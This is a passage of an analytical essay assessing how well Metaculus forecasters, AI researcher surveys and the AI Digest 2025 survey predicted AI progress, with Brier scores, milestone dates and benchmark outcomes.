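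The site's track record page scores either figure. Users choose the type of score, the category of questions, the range of dates and the moment at which each forecast is scored. In 2023, the page by default scored forecasts at the moment of resolution, when the answer was often nearly known. The alternative, "all times", averages the score over the whole life of the question. The choice between them makes a large difference. For the yes-or-no questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the Community Prediction scored 0.092 on the default setting and 0.126 on "all times".

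### The 2021 study

In July 2021 a volunteer researcher reviewed 259 AI questions on Metaculus and found 64 that had resolved and had some bearing on the speed of AI progress. The researcher used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, which gave every question equal weight and excluded the easy forecasts people make once the answer is obvious.

Forty-one of the 64 questions were yes-or-no, nearly all about whether some development would happen by a stated date, with a median horizon of 77 days. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected events, and 11 happened, so the forecasts were on average 16 percentage points too high. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events. AI questions aren't independent, so the true chance of such a shortfall is higher than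 2.5%. When the researcher used the crowd's more cautious 25th-percentile forecasts instead, the calculated chance rose to 25%.

The Brier score did not reveal this bias. It was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that the same forecasts would have averaged if perfectly calibrated. But someone who answered 27% every time, the share of events that happened, would have scored better, at 0.196. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the comparison shows how little the crowd gained by judging some events likelier than others.

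Of the 16 numerical questions, eight resolved on the faster side of the forecast and eight on the slower side. But the forecasters underestimated their uncertainty. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have fallen. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would produce so few about once in 500 tries. Both of these questions asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which a forecaster can mostly predict by extending the trend.

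The other seven questions asked for a date, and they show early-resolution bias in real data. Six of the seven events came earlier than forecast, five of them before the crowd's 25th percentile, which suggests serious underprediction only if we ignore the 34 date questions that were still open. The full set of 41 gives no support for underprediction and, if anything, points slightly the other way. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Even if we take the lowest probability in each of the researcher's bands, the crowd expected almost six of those 11 to happen, and four did. Of the 30 events it had thought less likely, three happened.

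*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the evidence that forecasters leaned towards expecting faster progress than occurred as weak and inconclusive, which seems right. Part of the lean may have had little to do with technology. Some events failed to happen because nobody tried to beat the benchmark, or because a team met the technical condition but didn't submit the work to a journal, as the rules required. The sample also depended on which questions had been settled. The person who had written many of the AI questions promised to settle up to 40 overdue ones, but had not done so 18 months later.

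### Was the crowd near chance?

In March 2023 a different analyst, using the track record page, reported that the Community Prediction had a mean Brier score of 0.237 on questions in the "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 on all questions. Since answering 50% every time scores 0.25, the analyst concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random. The analyst qualified this by noting that the weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category and that some AI questions were in other categories.

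Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. Staff members Mühlbacher and Scoblic objected to the sample and to the description "near chance". They pooled four AI-related categories, giving 64 resolved yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 resolved numerical questions with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
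| --- | --- | --- |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Answering 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Changing the sample moved the crowd's Brier score by 0.03, which is about as much as chance could. If a typical forecast is 30%, and such events happen 30% of the time, each question scores 0.09 or 0.49, and an average over 64 questions has a standard error of about 0.023. By that rough calculation, 0.207 is a little less than two standard errors better than 0.25, and 0.237, from 46 questions, is only half a standard error better, so the data could barely detect the difference the two sides were arguing about.

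The time of evaluation mattered more. Both figures are averages over each question's lifetime. In 2023, the March analyst also looked up the scores at fixed times before resolution.

| When the forecast stood | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| One month before | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
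| Six months before | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| One year before | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

Six months or more ahead, the crowd's median on AI was no better than always answering 50%, so "near chance" is a fair description. People planning for AI would most want to use these longer-range forecasts. But the counts are small, and each row covers a different set of questions, because only a question that had been open for a year can have a one-year score. This probably explains part of why the weighted forecast oddly seems to be more accurate further ahead. Across the site, questions that stay open longer tend to resolve "No" more often, and they are easier to score well on.

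A 50% forecast is the natural baseline for someone who knows nothing, but users of forecasting sites know that most of the events people ask about don't happen. In the artificial intelligence category, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. Forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. This is a harsh test because, like the 27% baseline in the 2021 data, it uses a rate known only after the questions resolved.

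Mühlbacher and Scoblic's main argument was that the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration, so nobody could conclude that the crowd was near chance. Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, so the crowd's score of 0.207 could reflect hard questions rather than poor forecasting. They also simulated outcomes for the 64 questions, with each resolving yes with exactly the probability that the crowd had given it. This made the crowd perfectly calibrated, yet it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

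Good calibration doesn't show that the forecasters beat chance. Someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probabilities match the frequencies, but does no better than chance. Beating chance requires giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The simulation is therefore a good defence only against the charge of bad calibration. The better evidence that the forecasters beat chance is their score on the wider sample, which was 17% lower than the score from answering 50% to every question. Across all topics, the reduction was about 50%.

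The numerical questions give stronger evidence of skill. The crowd's CRPS was 44% lower than that of a flat distribution, and when Mühlbacher and Scoblic resampled the questions, the chance of a score as poor as the flat distribution's was below 0.1%. But a flat distribution is easy to beat. If a question's range runs from 0 to 100 and any informed person would expect something between 40 and 60, beating the flat forecast takes very little skill. The reply didn't compare the crowd with a no-change forecast or with trend extrapolation, so it shows that forecasters knew something about these quantities, but not that they knew more than they could have learned by extrapolating the trend.

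The weighted forecast was slightly worse on these questions, though it was clearly better on yes-or-no questions. In the discussion under the reply, Metaculus attributed its poorer log score mainly to overconfidence. The crowd's distributions on the worst AI questions were already too narrow, and extremising narrowed them further. This agrees with the 2021 finding that only two of 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast distributions.

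### The AI Progress Tournament

These scores all combine forecasts of AI capability with forecasts on other questions about AI. The two can be separated in a set of questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019. Metaculus ran them as a tournament with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. The questions fell into four groups: the best benchmark scores, computing power (such as graphics-chip performance per dollar), the number of papers in certain fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

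By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each, Prieto found the percentile at which the true value fell in the Metaculus Prediction at the time the question closed. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant the forecast had underpredicted progress.

The percentiles were spread about evenly over all 69 questions, which suggests no overall bias, but this was because opposite biases in different groups cancelled out. Benchmark results came in higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts came in lower. Economic indicators also came in slightly lower, but by an amount that chance could explain. The gap between benchmarks and the other three groups was statistically significant in a regression, with p-values below 0.01.

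The underprediction of benchmarks is easier to believe than the overprediction, since paid forecasters made the same mistake on other benchmark questions. Much of the overprediction is weak evidence that the crowd expected too much AI progress. The largest misses on computing power came from graphics-chip prices, which rose sharply during the pandemic shortages, when cryptocurrency miners were also buying. Other computing-power questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which Prieto notes are mostly used for numerical simulations, not AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth.

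Accuracy was poor by the site's standards. The average log score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast placed on the true value, and a flat distribution scores 0. So 0.701 means that the forecasts typically gave the true value about twice the density that a flat distribution would have, and 2.17 means almost nine times.

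About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". The 70% is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast does not always beat the flat one. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats it on only 67% of throws, because the totals 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 come up a third of the time and the perfect forecast gives each of them less than the flat forecast's one-in-eleven chance. The comparison with 2.17 is also unfair to the tournament, because many of its questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus.

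Prieto found no relationship between the score and the time from closing to resolution, but this is weak evidence against that excuse. With 69 questions of four kinds, his analysis could have detected only a very large effect of horizon. His 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, a forecast made a year earlier could have lost up to 0.73, more than the average score.

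In Prieto's account, the largest misses weren't accidents of timing like the MATH result of June 2022. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

He also scored an older and smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, for which Metaculus had recruited some of its best forecasters and some AI safety experts. The average log score on its 11 resolved numerical questions was 1.766, much better than in the tournament. He found no evidence of bias in the forecasts on those questions or on the 23 yes-or-no questions. The comparison can't show whether better forecasters caused the higher score, because there were only 11 numerical questions, and they were chosen by someone else and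 covered different subjects.

Most of the tournament's resolved questions came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it, so the 2021 and 2023 analyses almost entirely cover earlier forecasts. In them, the crowd's Brier score on AI questions was between 0.20 and 0.24, and the direction of its error varied by topic.

### Questions opened since 2023

No one appears to have published a score for the AI questions that Metaculus opened in 2023 or later. The site's recent research measures how well AI systems forecast events, which doesn't show how accurately people forecast AI progress. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of that research, covers four quarterly contests between AI systems and the professional forecasters Metaculus hires, six other analyses, and a running leaderboard of AI models.

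The contests occasionally include a question about AI itself. In early 2025, one such question was whether any AI system would rank in the top 100 of the site's quarterly forecasting cup. According to Metaculus, the professionals put the chance at 0.7% and the AI systems at 81%, and it happened. The professionals had relied too much on early standings, in which the systems ranked 277th and 299th. The professionals' Brier score on the question was 0.99, worse than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad gold medal, although they had seen two more years of AI progress than the superforecasters had. This is a single question, picked out afterwards because the two groups disagreed so much, so it is weak evidence of how often such misses occur.

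*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of whether language models share human forecasters' biases, comes closest to giving a before-and-after score. It uses 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 20 forecasters. Spiro sorted some of them by topic and by whether they resolved before or after November 2022. For technology questions, the average signed error of the Community Prediction was +0.250 before that date and −0.081 after it.

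The apparent shift from expecting too much to expecting slightly too little rests on only 16 questions before the date and eight after. If it is real, it counts against the view that forecasters overcorrected after ChatGPT. With eight questions, one different outcome would move the average by 0.125, more than the whole of the later bias. Four different outcomes would have removed the earlier bias. The earlier figure agrees with the 2021 study, but this is hardly independent support, because both come from Metaculus and the two samples may share questions. Spiro suggests that technically minded forecasters may have learned to correct for hype, that the mix of questions may have changed, or that the shift may be noise, and says these explanations can't be told apart with these data.

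Technology is also a wider category than AI, and the split by resolution date puts some forecasts in the wrong period. For example, a question that opened in January 2020 and closed in January 2024 counts as a later question, but three of the four years covered by its time-averaged score fall before 2023. Filtering the track record page by resolution date creates the same problem. Selecting by opening date avoids it, but leaves out every long-horizon question that hasn't resolved yet.

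The mix of questions can affect a score even when the forecasters haven't changed. Suppose the crowd always forecasts benchmarks ten points too low and everything else ten points too high. A set with equal numbers of each has an average bias of zero, and a set with 80% benchmarks has a bias of −6. If question writers became more interested in benchmarks after 2022, which seems plausible, the crowd would appear to have become more cautious. The site's AI categories make this worse because they mix questions about what systems can do with questions on company funding, AI laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields.

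The public data would allow a much better test. Spiro collected the questions through the site's API, without an account, and could read the Community Prediction on particular dates. Spiro compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first after the start of February 2023, for 179 questions on all topics that were open throughout. The regression implies that the crowd had moved only about 6% of the way towards the eventual answer. The same method could be applied to AI questions alone, to compare forecasts on the same questions as forecasters learned more.

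Comparing the two periods would require taking every AI question whose fixed deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened, and recording the crowd's forecast at the same time before each deadline, perhaps six months. Benchmark questions would need to be scored separately from the rest, with signed errors as well as Brier scores for both groups. The scores that Metaculus now gives individual users are unsuitable for this comparison. The Peer score, for example, compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, and these scores always sum to zero, so they can't show whether the crowd as a whole has become more accurate.

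Such a test would also need many more questions than anyone has scored so far. By the rough calculation above, which assumes that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, it would take about 200 yes-or-no questions in each period for an improvement from 0.207 to 0.170 to equal two standard errors. Metaculus had 64 by May 2023.

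## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Metaculus and the 2022 tournament are weaker evidence of what AI researchers as a group expected, because anyone can forecast on Metaculus and the tournament recruited only a few AI specialists. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The 2016 and 2022 rounds count as earlier forecasts here, and the 2023 and 2024 rounds as later ones.

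The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The survey is best known for its forecast of the year in which machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, which can't be scored yet. But the researchers also gave dates for several dozen narrower tasks, and some of those dates have passed.

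The respondents are people who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

The survey's sample could bias its dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those people expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than the field as a whole would give.

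### Turning three answers into a curve

For questions about timing, AI Impacts asks half of the researchers how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a milestone has been reached. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

To combine the two halves, AI Impacts turns each person's three points into a full curve. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's answers, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The survey's "median" date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, rather than the median researcher's answer, and it may not match anyone's answer.

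Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. In one bad case, a researcher gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, the pooled result barely changed.

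The choice between a mean and a median matters more. Suppose three researchers give chances of 90%, 30% and 0% that a milestone will arrive by 2040, and 100%, 70% and 5% by 2060. The mean is 40% for 2040 and 58% for 2060, while the median is 30% and 70%. The mean starts above the median because a few people expect the milestone very early, then falls below it because a few expect it very late. Adamczewski found this pattern on every question he examined. He preferred the median, but his confidence that it was an improvement was "very low".

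Averaging the years respondents give, instead of their probabilities, doesn't work because a few enormous answers can distort the mean. When AI Impacts asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

### The wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts asks about general human-level performance in two ways. It asks some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 round, the forecast dates were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

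| Question and method, 2023 round | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The table gives Adamczewski's figures. His recalculation puts the occupations date at 2110 instead of 2116. His combined date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047, almost entirely because he included the occupations question. When he analyzed the questions separately, his method gave almost the same median years as AI Impacts' method. He also looked at seven academic works that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and found that six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

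Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The occupations question comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appears only in the tasks question. Some respondents may have considered physical work when answering about occupations but not about tasks.

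Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks researchers for years or for probabilities. The pooled 50% date for AI being able to do every task was 17 years away among researchers who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. A ten-year error in such a date could come from the researchers' beliefs or from the form of the question.

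### What it takes to score a dated milestone

After a milestone is reached, an evaluator can find the percentile of its actual date on the pooled forecast curve. For example, if machines first beat people at every task in 2031, that date will fall at the 20th percentile of the 2023 round's curve. If most milestones fall below the 50th percentile, progress was faster than researchers expected.

Pooling forecasts makes this test easier to pass. If one researcher is sure a milestone will be reached in the 2030s, another in the 2050s and a third in the 2090s, the average curve covers most of the century, and almost any outcome will fall somewhere in its middle. The pooled forecast could look reasonable even if all three researchers were badly overconfident. An outcome in the far tail of a pooled curve is therefore stronger evidence of a shared error than an outcome in the far tail of one person's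 curve.

The evaluator must also decide when each milestone was reached. The researchers were forecasting when each task would become feasible. The survey counts a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but it may have become feasible a year or more earlier. The lack of a demonstration is even weaker evidence about feasibility, since perhaps no lab thought the task worth the trouble. AI Impacts doesn't resolve the questions, so there is no official list of achieved tasks.

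The survey also includes tasks that machines may already do, because Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in the 2023 round, whether or not they considered them achieved. The gamma curve fitted to the answers covers only the time after the survey, so a task that machines can already do still gets a future date.

### Milestones that have come due

The table below compares forecasts for eight narrow tasks with what happened. "By 2033" means the pooled 2023 forecast gave the task at least a 50% chance within ten years, as it did for 33 of the 39 tasks. The outcomes are judgments, some easier to defend than others.

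| Task | 50% date, 2016 round | 50% date, 2023 round | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | About 2025 | By 2033 | 2020 |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | About 2024 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | By 2033 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | About 2023 |
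| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | Not asked | By 2028 | About 2025 |
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | About 2019 | By 2033 | Not by 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | By 2033 | Not by 2022 |

Atari is the clearest case. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. Codex, the OpenAI model that first powered GitHub's coding assistant, could write a sorting routine in 2021. The essay date relies on GPT-4, which got the top mark on the US Advanced Placement exam in American history in 2023. The translation date is the hardest to determine because the task covers most kinds of text in most widely spoken languages. The strongest evidence for the Putnam is a DeepSeek model that, by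 the company's own account, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in late 2025.

The error is the forecast date minus the actual date, so a positive error means that researchers underpredicted progress. For the five tasks from 2016 that machines have achieved, the errors are about 5, 3, 1, 3 and 25 years. The first four are modest for forecasts made four to seven years ahead. The 25-year error is on a mathematics question, and the paid forecasters of 2021 also made their biggest mistake in mathematics.

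Researchers were instead too optimistic about Angry Birds and folding laundry. Programs were still well behind good human players at Angry Birds in the early 2020s. Robots have folded clothes in company demonstrations, but none had come close to a shop worker's speed by 2022. Perhaps a leading lab could have solved Angry Birds by 2019 if it had tried. The forecast would then be correct by the survey's definition, though nobody can show this. The laundry forecast was more clearly too optimistic, because several well-funded groups were working on robots that handle cloth.

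Because the six achieved tasks were chosen for having happened, they are subject to early-resolution bias and can't show that researchers were too cautious overall. A fair test checks which of all the listed tasks were feasible on a single date. In early 2023 a volunteer on a public forum did this for the 2016 round, estimating that the researchers had expected nine of the narrow tasks to be feasible by then and judging that ten were. The Brier score was 0.21, a little better than always answering 50%. These are one person's judgments, but they don't suggest that researchers were much too cautious or much too optimistic about which tasks would be feasible within about seven years.

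The volunteer did that scoring around the time GPT-4 came out, so it leaves out most of what large language models have done since. Repeating it at the end of 2026 would be a better test and could include the 2022 round. The fairest date for scoring the 2023 round is the end of 2028. Researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do three tasks by then: fine-tune a language model, build a payment processing site from scratch, and produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents can probably do the two software tasks already.

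### Revised forecasts are not scored forecasts

The date for machines outperforming people at every task has changed a great deal since 2022.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for every task | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059 as the tasks date for the 2022 round, later revised to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The occupations date also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, when it was still 56 years later than the tasks date.

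We can't tell from these revisions whether the forecasts have become more accurate. If machines reach the milestone in 2035, the 2024 round will have been closer than the 2022 round, but if they reach it in 2070, the 18-year revision will have made the forecast worse.

The near-term forecasts provide a little information. The 2022 round gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2029, and the 2023 round gave the same chance by 2027. Machines hadn't reached it by early December 2026, which fits both forecasts about equally well.

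The direction of the revisions is slightly more informative. If a group's date is its best estimate, outsiders shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move next. All three revisions moved the date earlier, so the researchers as a group now think the previous dates were too late. But the first revision was only a year, and an unbiased group would move its date earlier three times in a row about one time in eight. The researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2024 could also have overreacted to ChatGPT.

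Part of each change could come from differences in who was surveyed. AI Impacts drew on two conferences in 2022 and six publication venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding venues affected opinion and found no notable effect. They also found that people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a large change in where respondents studied could move the pooled date by a few years even if nobody changed their mind.

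Forecast dates for narrow tasks moved far less than the date for the general milestone. The 2022 and 2023 rounds had 32 tasks in common, and their 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Over the same period, the date for the tasks milestone moved 13 years earlier, full automation of labor 48 years, and automating the job of AI researcher about 25 years, according to AI Impacts. One possible explanation is that people answer concrete questions from what they know, while their answers to general questions reflect the mood of the year.

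Part of the difference is arithmetic, though, because a task expected in eight years can't move 13 years closer. The average task's forecast date moved one year earlier, and because a year had passed between the rounds, the task became two years closer. For a task ten years away, that cuts the wait by a fifth. The wait for the tasks milestone fell from 38 years to 24, a little over a third, so the general forecast still moved proportionally more, but not 13 times as much.

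In 2016, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance that an AI system would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was about 2030. At least one of those forecasts must be off by nine years or more, but we can't yet say which.

### The unsolved mathematics problem

Researchers' forecast for one milestone may have become less accurate shortly before AI reached it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians have settled only one. The pooled forecast was 27 years, or about 2050.

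*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), an essay by a writer on AI and careers, gives the December 2024 survey's median forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem as about 2054. If that figure is right, the date moved about four years later, while the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved five years earlier, to 2042. The two dates are compatible, because human workers can't reliably solve Millennium problems either, so a machine could outperform them at every task without solving one. But it seems more likely that different researchers answered the two questions and nobody checked the answers against each other. The four-year shift may also be noise, because each narrow task got only about 250 estimates in 2023.

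In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the prize question of whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always stay smooth. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result, and Todd expects that this could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules also require publication and then about two years in which the solution wins general acceptance. The milestone therefore cannot be scored as achieved yet.

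If the proof holds up, it came 21 months after researchers forecast that it would take about 30 years. If the chance of success were the same every year and totaled 50% over 30 years, the chance within 21 months would be roughly 4%. Averaged forecasts tend to give the early years more weight than this, because they include the few researchers who expected a quick solution, so the pooled forecast may have put the chance somewhat higher. Even so, it would have given a proof this early a low probability. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

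The milestone may not depend on the Navier–Stokes proof. The survey's wording covers long-standing unsolved problems in general, with the Millennium problems as an example, and in October OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Whether AI has met the milestone depends on how old and prominent a problem must be, and on whether one solution is enough when the wording says "problems". Under a generous reading, AI may already have met it even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, while a strict reading could leave the question open for years after mathematicians accept the proof.

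## The open survey that forecast 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked people to forecast where eleven measures of AI would stand on 31 December 2025. Each measure had a published definition. By contrast, AI Impacts' respondents mostly date milestones that are years or decades away, and people can disagree about whether a machine has reached one. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It opened on 30 November 2024, closed on 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. All their answers are later forecasts, made 11 to 13 months ahead.

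### Who answered

Respondents came mainly through X, AI Digest's newsletter and the organisers' own networks. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) also advertised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI risk. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Only about 15% of all respondents therefore had more than five years' experience.

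Half of AI Digest's respondents gave 2030 or earlier as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every cognitive task, and 90% gave 2040 or earlier. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time gave a pooled date of 2042, though their definition included physical tasks. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

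AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open to anyone, unlike the persuasion tournament, whose organisers chose the participants, offered prizes and had them argue in teams for months. The survey's only reward was a possible place on a leaderboard, under a random ID by default. All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from 380 on the first benchmark to 317 on the last questions.

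Self-selection by AI enthusiasts could easily explain forecasts of too much progress, but not forecasts of too little. If the respondents expected too little, forecasters with more ordinary views probably underestimated progress by even more.

The organisers also gave everyone the current record on each benchmark and, where they had one, a human score. Even people who knew little about a test could start from a sensible number, but any error in these figures could mislead everyone.

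### The five benchmarks

Three of the tests involve a lot of programming. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as editing a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

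| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Share of the gain forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | 0.98 |

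The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents underpredicted Cybench and OSWorld and overpredicted SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the SWE-bench error (+0.55) is about as large as the OSWorld error (−0.57). The Cybench error is the largest on either scale.

Several of these outcomes have been corrected or are uncertain. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. It had called the forecast "fairly close" based on the lower figure. OSWorld's makers also keep changing the test. They altered most tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data, so the starting value and the outcome come from partly different tests.

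The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which ran only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them, in which case the near-perfect forecast would have been too low.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 FrontierMath problems that the survey covered and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores on the new version are higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the best systems of late 2025 would probably have scored more than 40.7% on the corrected version. But respondents were forecasting scores on the old version, and their starting values also came from it, so their forecasts should still be judged against 40.7%.

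### Why respondents overshot on SWE-bench and undershot on Cybench

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that coding problems suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others expected fast progress because AI companies tune their models to this test and lead their announcements with it. Still others argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast scores near 90%, where they expected them to level off.

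Epoch AI broadly agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because separate analyses put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%, and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model had.

A later audit suggests that faulty problems are a better explanation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. One problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the 88% forecast.

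The ceiling isn't very firm, because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the models OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. This also weakens the evidence from the 87% of problems that at least one model solved, since some of those solutions may have come from memory. Faulty tests lowered the final score and leaked answers raised it, both by unknown amounts. Respondents overpredicted the score by seven points, but that error is weak evidence of whether they expected too much of AI's coding ability.

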